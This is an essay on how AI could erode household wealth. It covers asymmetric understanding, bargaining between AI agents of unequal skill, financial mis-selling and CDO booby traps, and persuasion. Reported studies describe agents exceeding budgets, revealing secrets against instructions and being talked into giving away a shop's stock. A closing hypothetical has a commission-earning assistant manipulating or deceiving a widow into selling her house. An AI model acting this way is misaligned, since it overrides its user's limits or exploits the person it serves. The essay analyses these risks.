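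Index investors rely on other people to study companies and keep share prices reasonable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Brunnermeier expects relying on them to become less attractive if AI traders move prices for reasons that humans cannot interpret. Index holders would still earn the average return, as Sharpe's arithmetic implies, but they would have less reason to trust the price on the days they bought or sold. A retiree who sold 4 percent of her holdings a year at prices 5 percent too low would lose a tolerable 0.2 percent of her wealth a year.

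### Asymmetric understanding

In his paper for the August 2026 meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier argues that AI could create a deeper problem than *asymmetric information*, in which one party knows facts that the other lacks but both could describe and understand them. Akerlof's car buyer doesn't know whether the engine is faulty, but he knows what a faulty engine is. A mechanic could inspect the engine, or the seller could offer a warranty. In what Brunnermeier calls *asymmetric understanding*, one party cannot interpret how the other decides, even in principle. Full disclosure would not help, because the weaker party could not understand what it was told.

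He defines understanding relative to a question. A person understands something if more correct detail would not change the answer their picture of it gives. People used aspirin for about seven decades before a scientist explained how it works in 1971, and the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. Doctors had therefore already understood aspirin well enough to decide whether to prescribe it. Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when one understands how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong.

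Brunnermeier's main example is Go. In March 2016, the AI system AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators worked out the move's logic, so it lasts only as long as nobody can translate the system's reasoning into human terms. An AI trader is also harder to deal with than aspirin, because it can adapt to what people believe about it and may exploit a rule of thumb that worked the year before.

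Economists have models of *unawareness*, in which some possibilities never occur to a person. In a standard model, a person who doesn't know whether something will happen still gives it some probability, however small. In some models of contracts, one side is aware of contingencies that the other has not foreseen. For example, a homeowner might sign an insurance policy without ever having thought of sinkholes, while the insurer has thought of them and excluded them.

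Brunnermeier thinks these models come close to what he means. But the homeowner understands the risk of sinkholes as soon as someone mentions it and can ask for cover, while someone facing an AI system might not be able to grasp the missing idea even after hearing it. The system might also predict her behavior better than she could predict its, which a model of unawareness need not include. A model in which one side reasons further ahead doesn't capture this gap either, because the bettor who stopped a step too early in Milgrom and Stokey's example could follow the rest of the argument if someone showed it to him.

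Brunnermeier offers this as a scenario to prepare for, and expects that AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh its dangers. Much of his argument about markets extends Akerlof's. Prices normally reveal some of what informed traders know, which reassures everyone else. If humans could no longer learn anything from prices, they would withdraw from trading sooner, and more markets would break down.

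He therefore proposes *segmented markets*, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading by AI systems. Less sophisticated traders could then keep trading on their own terms instead of giving up. If the AI venue malfunctioned, essential trading could move to the human one. This would make it more realistic for a regulator to switch off AI trading in an emergency, because today's human traders could not replace the algorithms that supply most of the market's liquidity. A human venue would also preserve trading skills, much as using a map preserves skills that people lose with satellite navigation. In normal times, however, segmentation would reduce liquidity and make risk-sharing less efficient.

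In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a separate venue helps uninformed traders by reducing the fraction of informed ones. If that fraction fell from 20 percent to 5 percent, an uninformed trader's loss would fall from $2 to 50 cents. But the venue would have to keep informed traders out. A human entering orders recommended by an AI system looks like any other customer, and he would have a strong reason to trade there because the other traders know the least.

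### Refusing what you do not understand

Unequal understanding undermines Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, which assumes that traders agree on how to interpret information and can work out what other people's willingness to trade implies. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that this is too much to expect even of humans, because it assumes that every trader can calculate the equilibrium price. An owner who cannot make sense of the other side's decisions certainly cannot calculate that price.

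An owner can still refuse to trade. She knows that turning down an optional bet leaves her with what she had, even if she can't follow the AI system's reasoning, just as doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain before they knew how it worked. Bargaining for a safe price is much less reliable. The landowner who asked for $90 relied on knowing that her land was worth at most $100 to her. If it had a use she had never imagined and could be worth up to $1,000, she would be selling land worth $530 on average for $90.

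Refusing to trade protects an owner only if she does it consistently, which is hardest when an offer looks like a bargain. Expert commentators misread AlphaGo's move as a blunder, and an owner may likewise think an AI system is overpaying for her shares. If she makes an exception whenever the other side seems to be making a mistake, she will accept the offers she should fear most. Overconfident owners may not think they need the rule.

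She also cannot refuse every trade, because she has to buy food, housing and medical care. For ordinary goods, she can shop where sellers charge everyone the same posted price, which better-informed customers help keep down. This doesn't help when she buys something tailored to her, such as a course of treatment or a long-term care contract.

An owner can also lose money by doing nothing. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and offers its shareholders one new share at $5 for every share they own. One owner ignores the letter because she doesn't understand it, and all the others accept. The company is now worth about $1,500 and has nearly 200 shares, so each share is worth about $7.50 and she has lost about a quarter of her investment. She would have lost almost nothing if the company had been obliged to sell her unused right to someone else and send her the money. Whether an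 owner can safely ignore an offer therefore depends on what the law or the contract provides for people who do not reply.

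## Bargaining through AI agents of unequal ability

An owner who can't avoid trading could let an AI agent bargain for her. But the other side will probably have an agent too, and it may be better than hers. Since 2025, researchers have had AI agents of unequal ability haggle with one another, and the stronger ones have usually got better prices. The effect on an owner's wealth depends on whether her weaker agent just gains less from each deal or makes deals she should have refused.

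### Gaining less and losing money

Suppose a woman would sell her bicycle for anything above $40, and a buyer would pay anything up to $60. The *bargaining range* is the gap between these two reservation prices, and a sale within it gives them $20 of gain to divide. At $50, each gains $10. If her agent is weak and sells at $41, she gains $1 and the buyer gains $19. She gains $9 less than she would have at $50, but she is still better off than if she had kept the bicycle. As long as her agent refuses anything below $40, and the bicycle really is worth $40 to her, the sale can't make her worse off, however clever the buyer is.

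She loses wealth outright only if something else goes wrong. Her agent could breach her limit and accept $35. She could be mistaken about the bicycle's value. If collectors would pay $300 for it, a sale at $55 looks good to her but costs her $245. Or an agent shopping for her could pay a fair price for something she doesn't want.

Forgone gains still reduce her savings when she is the buyer. If she pays $59 for a bicycle she could have bought for $50, she values the bicycle more than the money, but she has $9 less to save.

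In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models with these same limits of 40 and 60, and each model played 120 games as seller and 120 as buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller but a weak buyer, so an agent may serve its owner well in one role and poorly in the other. In further games between copies of the same model, the seller's opening price largely predicted the final price.

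### Project Deal

The best evidence from real people and real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

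Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned that some markets mixed models, and which market was real, only after answering a survey. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

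Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare the prices different agents got for the same item. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. If the models were equally good, differences this large would arise by chance about 3 percent and 1.5 percent of the time, respectively. For one lab-grown ruby, an Opus agent asked $60 and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 and sold it for $35. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some of the price difference may reflect Opus's skill at finding keen customers rather than at haggling.

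The average price was only $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its user 12 or 13 percent. If an owner with $1 million spent $50,000 a year and overpaid by 12 percent on everything, she would lose about $6,000 a year, or 0.6 percent of her wealth. Most people don't haggle over most of what they buy, so the actual loss would be smaller.

The participants did not seem to notice the difference. When they scored the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 favoring neither side, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. With so few people, this is consistent with indifference, but also with a fairly strong preference for Opus. The 11 were not necessarily mistaken, since the two agents had bought and sold different things, and someone might reasonably prefer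 Haiku's purchases despite the prices.

One man arrived at the exchange to find that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The agent used Opus, so even a better model can make unwanted purchases, at least when its only information about the buyer comes from a short interview.

The experiment was a mild test. The sums were small, the participants were volunteers from an AI company dealing with colleagues they would see again, and nobody was trying to trick the agents. An AI agent that ran a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom faced a harder test. Journalists there talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

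### Fewer blunders, but still worse terms

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured poor terms and outright errors. They collected 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and real estate) and had nine models bargain over a random 50 of them, with each model facing every other as both buyer and seller. They told both agents the retail price, but told only the seller the wholesale cost. Buyers' budgets ranged from 20 percent above retail to 20 percent below wholesale. When the budget was below wholesale, the right decision was to walk away.

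Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its user by having DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer, negotiate with itself, then replacing one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more, and weak sellers got 7 to 14 percent less. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' figure as lost earnings, but it measures the fall in price, so profits would have fallen by a larger percentage. A dealer who paid $80 for something and sells it for $86 instead of $100 gets 14 percent less money and 70 percent less profit. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably had a large influence on the result.

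Some agents also disobeyed their users. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases and sold below cost in about 8 percent, compared with 1.7 and 0.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Other buying agents paid more than the retail price. Typically the seller asked what they could spend, they revealed it despite their instructions, and the seller quoted a price to match. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less hard and won discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller than buyers with small budgets did. A rich owner might therefore get better prices if her agent didn't know how rich she was.

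Newer models make far fewer of these errors. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models that were told to reject any contract that would lose money. When the models bargained with copies of themselves, the three weakest agreed to loss-making contracts 19.2 percent of the time. The three middle models did so 0.6 percent of the time, and the three best never did. Two older models that do not reason step by step before answering made nearly all the errors.

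The stronger agent got better terms. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it kept about 65 percent of the joint gain. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept only 48 percent as the seller. GPT-5.2 did better partly by holding out longer. But general ability was not the only factor. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

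The user's instructions can matter as well, though in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analyzes a large competition between AI negotiators, reports that agents with warm instructions did well and that assertive ones were better at claiming value. Liang and Xu varied how much each side was supposed to lose from delay. In games between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share of the gain ranged from about 26 percent when only the seller could easily wait to about 67 percent when only the buyer could.

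Skill at haggling may matter less than an owner's other decisions. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run simulated online shops for a year. Software with fixed rules decided how the suppliers bargained. An agent that accepted a supplier's first quote would have kept half of the bargaining range, and the models kept between 60 and 81 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best but finished eighth, with ¥259,000. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with ¥1.43 million, although it kept only 67 percent of the range and spent 18 percent of its purchasing budget with fraudulent suppliers. Ten of the 90 simulated businesses went bankrupt, none of them because of bad haggling. The usual cause was buying stock that they never sold.

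### How far the gap could widen

In the experiments so far, the weaker side has generally got worse terms when the gap in ability was bigger. Zhu and colleagues compared six versions of one Qwen model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, and found that the larger versions got better deals both as buyers and as sellers.

Training an agent specifically to bargain can widen the gap much more. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a medium-sized model practice buying products, rewarding it according to how much of the bargaining range it captured and penalizing it for exceeding its budget. The table shows the average share of the range that the buyer kept.

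| Seller | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 44% | 84% |
| Insulting | 5% | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 18% | 41% |
| Refuses nearly all offers | 0% | 2% | 13% |

If these shares applied to the bicycle, GPT-5.4 would pay the ordinary seller about $51, and the trained model would pay about $43. The trained model learned to open very low and to bluff. With a budget of $56 for one product, it offered $10, later said it could go no higher than $30, and bought the product for $30. Bargaining this hard also lost it some deals. It reached a deal with GPT-5.4 only 75 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent when GPT-5.4 was the buyer.

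If the weaker side knows what things are worth to it and keeps to its limits, its loss on each deal has to level off as the stronger agent improves. Once the buyer can get the bicycle for $43, further improvement is worth at most $3 to it, because the seller won't accept less than $40. The maximum loss can still be very large, as with the treatment that costs $1 to provide and is worth $1,000 to the patient. This limit disappears if the stronger agent can change the weaker side's mind about the value, since a seller who comes to believe that her $40 bicycle is worth $10 will sell it for $15.

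Today's agents may also be a poor guide to what better ones could do. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could mostly say what the other side wanted but did not reliably use it to plan their offers. An agent that did could presumably get more out of a deal.

### Rival offers and posted prices

Competition helps a weak bargainer by narrowing the range of prices left to negotiate. Suppose a second buyer offers the woman $55 for her bicycle. She now has no reason to accept less than $55 from the first buyer, whose agent has only $5 left to bargain over. Her own agent doesn't need to be clever to protect her this way, but it does need to look for other offers and use them.

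Current models are not good at bargaining. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI sellers dealt with several buyers at once and had too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. General-purpose models tended to focus on the highest early bid instead of finding out who could pay most. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models often made the same extreme opening offers whether or not they had a good alternative, and they conceded more when their position was strong. In the simulated shops, however, competition seemed to work against the toughest suppliers, who made up 11 percent of the honest suppliers but received under 5 percent of the money that agents spent with honest ones.

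Posted prices remove most of the advantage of bargaining skill. If a shop charges everyone $50 and never haggles, strong and weak agents pay the same. In the training experiment, the closest thing to a posted price was the seller who refused nearly all offers. Against that seller, the trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 fell from 40 percentage points to about 12.

A posted price does not stop an agent from misjudging value when it chooses what to buy. Nordqvist's *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (2026) describes a McGill University test in which eight models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and inspecting a product's details carried a cost. Manic's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026) reports that nine models fell for an obviously fake deal on 37 percent of 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips, and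 that only Claude Opus never did.

The companies that make bargaining agents could also restrain them. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they represent a client without crushing the other side. An owner would benefit only if the people she dealt with chose a restrained agent, and they might prefer one that got them more.

### Disadvantages that nobody notices

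An owner who knows that her agent is weak can replace it if she can get a better one. The man with two snowboards knew at once that something had gone wrong, but an owner whose agent gets her a poor price is unlikely to find out from her own deals. When she sells her bicycle for $41, she can't tell whether the buyer would have stopped at $42 or paid $60.

Participants in the real Project Deal market took part in about five deals each on average. Anthropic had data on 782 deals from four markets, with many of the same goods selling repeatedly, yet its price estimates were only moderately distinguishable from chance. Nobody could have detected a $2.50 disadvantage from five deals in a single market.

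AI agents with a year of records did little better. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices over the year when they reordered an item from the same honest supplier. The agents also kept going back to suppliers who cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier more than once. The agents got no message identifying which supplier had sent a bad batch, so they saw only that they had less money.

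Someone who can compare many people's deals has a much better chance of noticing that an agent bargains badly. A consumer group or a regulator could send different agents to buy the same goods, much as Anthropic did, and publish the results. It would have to repeat the test whenever companies changed their models and cover the kinds of deals people make, since a test of buyers would not reveal Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller.

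An owner who doesn't know how good her agent is can also protect herself by giving it firm limits, which newer models mostly keep to. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to sell aggressively got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices, though some of them may have had better things to sell. But to set a sensible limit, an owner has to know what her property is worth. She can look up what similar bicycles have sold for, but a stake in a new company or a contract that pays out only under certain conditions is much harder to value.

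## Complex financial products and mis-selling

Banks and insurers have long sold complicated contracts to people who could not work out what they were worth.

*Mis-selling* means breaching a duty to a customer by selling him a financial product that doesn't suit him, or by not telling him enough to judge it. Fraud requires deceit, such as selling shares in a mine that doesn't exist, but a mis-seller may never say anything false. A product that leaves the buyer worse off wasn't necessarily mis-sold. Suppose a farmer with a variable-rate loan knowingly pays a bank to fix his interest rate at 5 percent, and rates then fall to 2 percent. He would have been better off doing nothing, but he got the protection he wanted. If the bank had recommended the same contract to a cautious man with no loan, that would have been mis-selling, even if rates had risen and he had made money.

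### How complexity earns money

A seller can profit from a confusing price even when it has many rivals and nobody lies. Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a Hilton hotel in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). A room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which they don't think about when they book. For simplicity, Gabaix and Laibson assume these extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, because that plus the $20 from extras covers the $100 cost.

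A rival called Transparent then charges $100, makes its extras free and warns everyone about Hilton's. A guest who hears the warning can still book at Hilton, bring a cell phone and take a taxi, which costs her perhaps $10 in inconvenience. Her total is $90, so she stays with Hilton. Transparent has taught Hilton's guests to save money without winning any of them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the *curse of debiasing*, and because of it neither hotel has a reason to educate guests.

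If all guests thought ahead, they would assume that a hidden price was high, and hotels would do better to reveal it. Hiding the price works only if enough guests are careless. With the same numbers, if 70 percent of guests overlook the extras, the room price settles at $86. Careless guests pay $106, and careful ones pay $96 including their inconvenience, so Transparent still attracts nobody. Careful guests would prefer Transparent only if fewer than half of all guests were careless.

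Hilton makes no profit in any of these cases. The careless guests' money subsidizes the careful guests, who pay less for a room than it costs Hilton to provide. If most careless customers were human and most careful ones were AI systems, humans could lose wealth to AI systems through shops and banks that earned only normal profits.

Gabaix and Laibson cite a report that only 3 percent of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought their printer, though ink costs ten times as much as the machine over its life. They expect investment companies to keep quiet about their products too. If a company explained why picking shares rarely works, its customers would switch to index funds, which earn it very little.

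### What buyers have lost

A *structured product* is a bank's promise to pay an investor according to a formula, usually linked to share prices. In *The Dark Side of Financial Innovation*, Henderson and Pearson (2009) studied SPARQS, the most popular exchange-listed structured product linked to shares. They estimated its value and found it so overpriced that buyers could expect to earn less than the riskless interest rate. In the 2011 published version, the average margin built into the price was 8 percent. An owner who put a fifth of her wealth into such products every year would lose about 1.6 percent of her wealth a year, and after 50 years she would have less than half of what she would otherwise have had.

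A single, unusually bad product might have become popular because of how the bank marketed it. Célérier and Vallée (2015) looked at the European retail market more broadly and compared products by the complexity of their payoff formulas. The more complex products advertised higher headline rates, the return an investor gets if things go well, and more often exposed investors to losing everything. Products that were complex or had high headline rates were more profitable for the banks and performed worse afterwards. Banks also issued more of them when ordinary interest rates were low and savers were presumably keenest to find something better.

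Vokata (2022) points out that buyers may want things researchers can't observe, so a high price does not prove that a product was designed to exploit them. This is a fair objection to much of the European evidence. It is weaker against the SPARQS evidence, because someone who takes the risk of owning shares while expecting to earn less than a government bill pays would have to enjoy the gamble.

The largest British scandal involved a simpler product, payment protection insurance (PPI). Lenders sold it alongside loans and credit cards, to cover the repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost his job. Like Hilton's parking, it was an expensive extra that customers bought while thinking about something else. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Its *PPI complaints* describes the policies as often poor value, with sellers taking unfair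 amounts of commission. By April 2021, firms had refunded over £38.3 billion.

Customers made more than 32.4 million complaints, so the average refund was nearly £1,200 per complaint, including those that failed. According to the FCA, firms paid in over 80 percent of cases where the customer had had a policy. This is good evidence that the law can return money on a huge scale. But customers had to complain to get it, and those who never checked generally got nothing. Many complained only after the regulator set a deadline of August 2019, which it advertised for two years. They made 8.9 million complaints in the last 14 months of that period, compared with 3.7 million in the first ten.

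### The company with an economist

Ille Papier-Service, a German manufacturer of hygiene products, had an employee with a degree in economics. It entered a *CMS spread ladder swap* on Deutsche Bank's advice. In a swap, two parties agree to pay each other interest on a reference sum that neither lends. Mondaq's *Interest rate swap judgement by the BGH* explains that Ille's payments depended on the gap between ten-year and two-year euro interest rates. The bank could lose at most 3 percent of the reference sum a year, while Ille's possible loss had no limit.

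A simplified version shows how the losses could build up. Suppose the reference sum is €2 million and the bank always pays 3 percent. The company pays 1.5 percent in the first year. In each later year, if the gap is below one percentage point, the company's rate rises by three times the shortfall. If the gap is wider, the rate drops, but never below zero. The product is called a ladder because each year's rate starts from the last one. If the gap stays at 0.2 points, the company's rate climbs by 2.4 points a year and reaches 8.7 percent in the fourth year. That year the company owes €174,000 and receives €60,000.

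On the day of the trade, the swap had a market value of minus €80,000 for Ille, so Ille would have had to pay someone about that much to take it over. Deutsche Bank did not mention this, according to Mondaq's *Deutsche Bank liable in misselling suit about spread ladder swaps*. The gap between the two rates then moved against Ille, which lost far more than €80,000.

On March 22, 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered the bank to pay €541,074 plus interest. The judgment, *Bankenhaftung aus Anlageberatung* (2011), holds that a bank must ask about a client's appetite for risk before recommending an investment, unless it already knows. The employee's degree did not by itself show that she understood this swap. Clifford Chance's *New information and disclosure requirements for banks* (2011) summarizes the ruling as requiring the bank, with a product this complex, to make sure that the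 client knew as much about the risks as it did. The bank also had to disclose the swap's negative starting value, because building that value into the formula gave it a conflict of interest. American Banker's *Deutsche Loses Swap Case* quotes the presiding judge as saying that "a loss to the customer works to the bank's advantage" when the bank is the seller, but that as an adviser it had to guard the customer's interest.

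Most of Ille's loss came from a bet that went badly, since only €80,000 of it existed at the start. The court still made the bank repay the whole loss because the bank had given Ille bad advice about whether to bet.

Later rulings narrowed the protection. In January 2015 the court found that a bank advising a client on a swap with a third party had no duty to disclose the swap's starting value (Noerr, *German Federal Court of Justice passes further judgement on swap transactions*). In another case, the court sent a town's claim back to the appeal court because the town might have known about the swap's negative value when it signed (Reed Smith, *New decision on banks duties re interest rate swaps*, 2016).

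The standard of equal knowledge would be hard to apply to an AI seller. A bank can teach a finance director how a swap works, but if Brunnermeier is right that people may be unable to interpret some AI decisions even in principle, no explanation would let a human customer know as much as the seller. A court that took the standard literally would then have to forbid the sale.

### Hiding bad loans

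Any rival bank could have calculated the starting value of Ille's swap, but perhaps only the seller can value some other products. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives a fanciful example. A seller multiplies two large secret numbers and writes the 1,000-digit result into a contract. The contract pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the factors. The seller knows the factors and so has a good idea of what the contract is worth. Nobody else can find them in any plausible amount of time, so even Goldman Sachs would not know what to pay for it.

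A sensible buyer would refuse anything so strange, but Arora and colleagues argue that a seller could do much the same with ordinary-looking bundles of loans. A *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO, is a security whose payments come from a pool of loans. The simplest version they consider pays a fixed sum unless too many of the loans default. If too many do, it pays nothing and the seller keeps whatever the remaining loans bring in.

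Suppose a seller creates 1,000 of these products, each with 100 loans, and each loan has an even chance of default. A product fails if more than 65 of its loans default, which happens by chance about once in a thousand times. Now suppose 3 percent of all the loans are certain to default, and only the seller knows which. If he puts three of them into each product, two or three products fail. If he instead puts 30 into each of 100 products, about 46 products fail. Arora and colleagues call these 100 products a *booby trap*.

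Buyers can see which group each loan comes from, such as New Jersey mortgages to people with a certain credit score, but not which groups are bad. To rule out a trap, they must check that no set of groups appears together too often in any set of products. If there are 1,000 groups and 30 are bad, there are more than 10^57 sets to try. A computer could find the trap by a shortcut in an example this small, because the trap would be dense, but the seller can make it sparser in a larger portfolio.

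Let N be the number of loan groups, M the number of products and D the number of loans in each product. Suppose the seller traps m products by putting d extra loans, drawn from about n bad groups, into each. A trapped product then shares about md²/n more groups with the other products than chance would predict. But chance alone makes the number of shared groups vary by about D√(M/N), so if md²/n is much smaller than this, counting them won't reveal the trap. Arora and colleagues' *densest subgraph assumption* is that no efficient method can detect the trap in this range, provided that d is around √D, n is comfortably larger than √N, and m is comfortably larger than √M.

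If it holds, bundling can make buyers worse off than buying the loans directly. In an example with 40,000 groups and 10,000 products of 10,000 loans each, bad groups would cost buyers n if they bought the loans directly. Ignoring constant factors, bundling reduces that loss to 0.04n when the seller mixes the bad groups in at random, but raises it to 2n when he plants a trap. With more typical CDOs, which pass losses on gradually instead of paying all or nothing, even a trap costs buyers only about 0.02n.

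A more intelligent buyer would be no safer, because the assumption applies to every computer. A human seller could fool a far more capable AI buyer this way. Whoever assembles the products has the advantage, so it would hurt human owners mainly if AI systems assembled most of them.

Nobody has proved the assumption. A fast general method for solving every problem whose answers are easy to check would refute it. Whether such a method exists is known as the P versus NP question, which was still open when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported on it in late November in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Researchers trust the assumption largely because attempts to solve similar problems have failed. The best known of these is the planted clique problem, which is to detect a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random network. No known efficient method finds groups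 much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026), from November 2026, bases an encryption scheme partly on the problem's presumed difficulty.

Ghosal and colleagues also note that a hidden-subgraph assumption much like Arora's resists all *low-degree* methods, which combine information about small patterns in the network. But nobody has shown that the assumption follows from the planted clique conjecture. Resistance to low-degree methods is also weaker evidence than it once seemed. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) constructs problems on which those methods fail but a simple test quickly succeeds.

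AI systems could also overturn assumptions of this kind. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some hard problems must take to solve, and published the proof along with a version written for a computer proof checker (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The proof does not give a practical way to find booby traps. Basu and Sabin also report speculation that AI companies are keeping some results on encryption to themselves. So although no one seems to have publicly disproved the densest subgraph assumption, it is less safe to rely on than in 2012. If one company privately found a shortcut, it could check everything it bought for booby traps, an ability its own customers would lack.

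### Remedies and their weaknesses

Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable bargain once someone has sued, while regulators mostly try to prevent bad sales or make firms pay for them.

Disclosure works best when the customer can learn most of what he needs to know from one number. Ille already had the swap's formula, which did not help, but if Deutsche Bank had told it that the swap was worth minus €80,000, any manager could have asked why. Disclosure would not prevent the booby trap in Arora and colleagues' model, where every buyer can already see the full contents of every product.

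A suitability test requires the seller to ask about a customer's knowledge, aims and tolerance for risk before recommending anything. The firm that profits from the sale usually gives the test and can steer the answers. General questions also don't establish whether a customer understands an unusual product, as the court recognized when it discounted the economist's degree.

Cooling-off periods let customers cancel within a few days or weeks, which helps those who signed under pressure and soon regret it. A cooling-off period would have helped Ille only if someone had valued the swap for the company before the deadline, and many PPI customers took years to realize that they had anything to complain about.

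Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, regulates results more directly. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to charge a price that is reasonable for what the customer gets. For PPI, a regulator could have compared the premiums people paid with the claims insurers paid out, without asking what customers had understood. Judging results is much harder for a pension product whose results take 30 years to appear, or for an investment that fails in a recession along with other investments.

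A duty about outcomes might work against the booby trap, depending on what the regulator has to prove. Buyers who expected two or three failures and got 46 would know something was wrong, but in some of Arora and colleagues' models they still could not prove that the seller had tampered with the pools. A rule that made the seller pay for unexpected failures would not require that proof. It would also make honest sellers insure their customers against bad luck, and the sellers would charge for that insurance.

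Regulators can also ban a product. The FCA bans firms from selling retail customers binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing. But sellers can change a product's formula and name to get around a ban, and an AI system could draft new variants far faster than officials could read them.

Many of these protections are weaker for rich customers, whom the law presumes to be sophisticated. *Policy Issues Raised by Structured Products* describes American rules under which people with a net worth of $1 million, or an income of $200,000, could buy structured products not registered with the regulator. (Congress later excluded the value of a person's main home from net worth.) Sellers saw these investors as an attractive market. People can pass such a test by inheriting money, or simply as their existing wealth grows. Someone with $500,000 that grows at 6 percent a year becomes a millionaire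 in under 12 years without learning anything about finance. In a booming AI economy, a fixed threshold would soon remove protection from most people with wealth to lose.

### When the regulator is outmatched too

A regulator that can't value a product can't tell whether the seller has described it fairly or whether it suits the customer. It could still enforce rules that depend on things anyone can count, such as a ban on retail contracts in which customers can lose more than they put in. That ban would have capped a loss like Ille's. A ban on all-or-nothing payoffs would greatly reduce the damage from booby traps without anyone having to find them.

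Another possibility is to use the seller's knowledge to protect the customer. Suppose a bank had to buy back any product, for a month after selling it, at 1 percent below the price it charged. A bank that overcharged by 8 percent would lose money whenever a customer's adviser noticed and told him to return the product. Quoting a false value would not help the bank, because it would have to pay whatever it quoted. The rule would not protect customers against a booby trap, since no adviser could tell them which products to return.

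A regulator could require approval for each new financial product, as drug regulators do for medicines, instead of banning bad ones. Arora and colleagues mention that critics called for this after the financial crisis, while others warned that it would harm markets. Regulators can approve a product without fully understanding how it works, as with aspirin. But trials would be less reliable for financial products than for drugs, because a seller could treat customers well during a trial and badly afterwards, and many products look safe until a crisis.

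The most robust rule may be to let retail customers buy only from a short list of simple products, such as insured bank deposits and index funds, unless a regulator can show that something else is safe. New variants would be illegal by default, however many an AI system produced. The rule would also block complex products that would have benefited customers. Customers would lose little if the simple products kept earning good returns, but an owner limited to listed shares could miss much of the growth of private AI companies.

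## Persuasion and undue influence

An owner can also lose money on a contract she fully understands, if someone persuades her to want it. A house sale is much simpler than a spread ladder swap, but a good persuader could still lower the price she is willing to accept.

### Five ways to sell a house

Suppose a widow owns a house worth $600,000, and the company behind her AI assistant earns a commission if she sells it.

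The assistant *informs* her if it tells her what she would want to know before deciding, whether or not the facts favor selling. That includes the likely price, the cost of a new roof, the rent on an apartment and the commission. It *persuades* her if it argues openly for selling, with reasons she can check and reject. For example, if she has complained that the stairs hurt her knees, it might point out that a ground-floor apartment has none.

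It *manipulates* her if it gets around her judgment, perhaps by raising the subject on the anniversary of her husband's death, when she is likely to feel loneliest. It *deceives* her if it deliberately makes her believe something false, such as that the city will soon build a highway behind her garden. It *coerces* her if it takes away her other options, for example by refusing to pay her bills until she signs.

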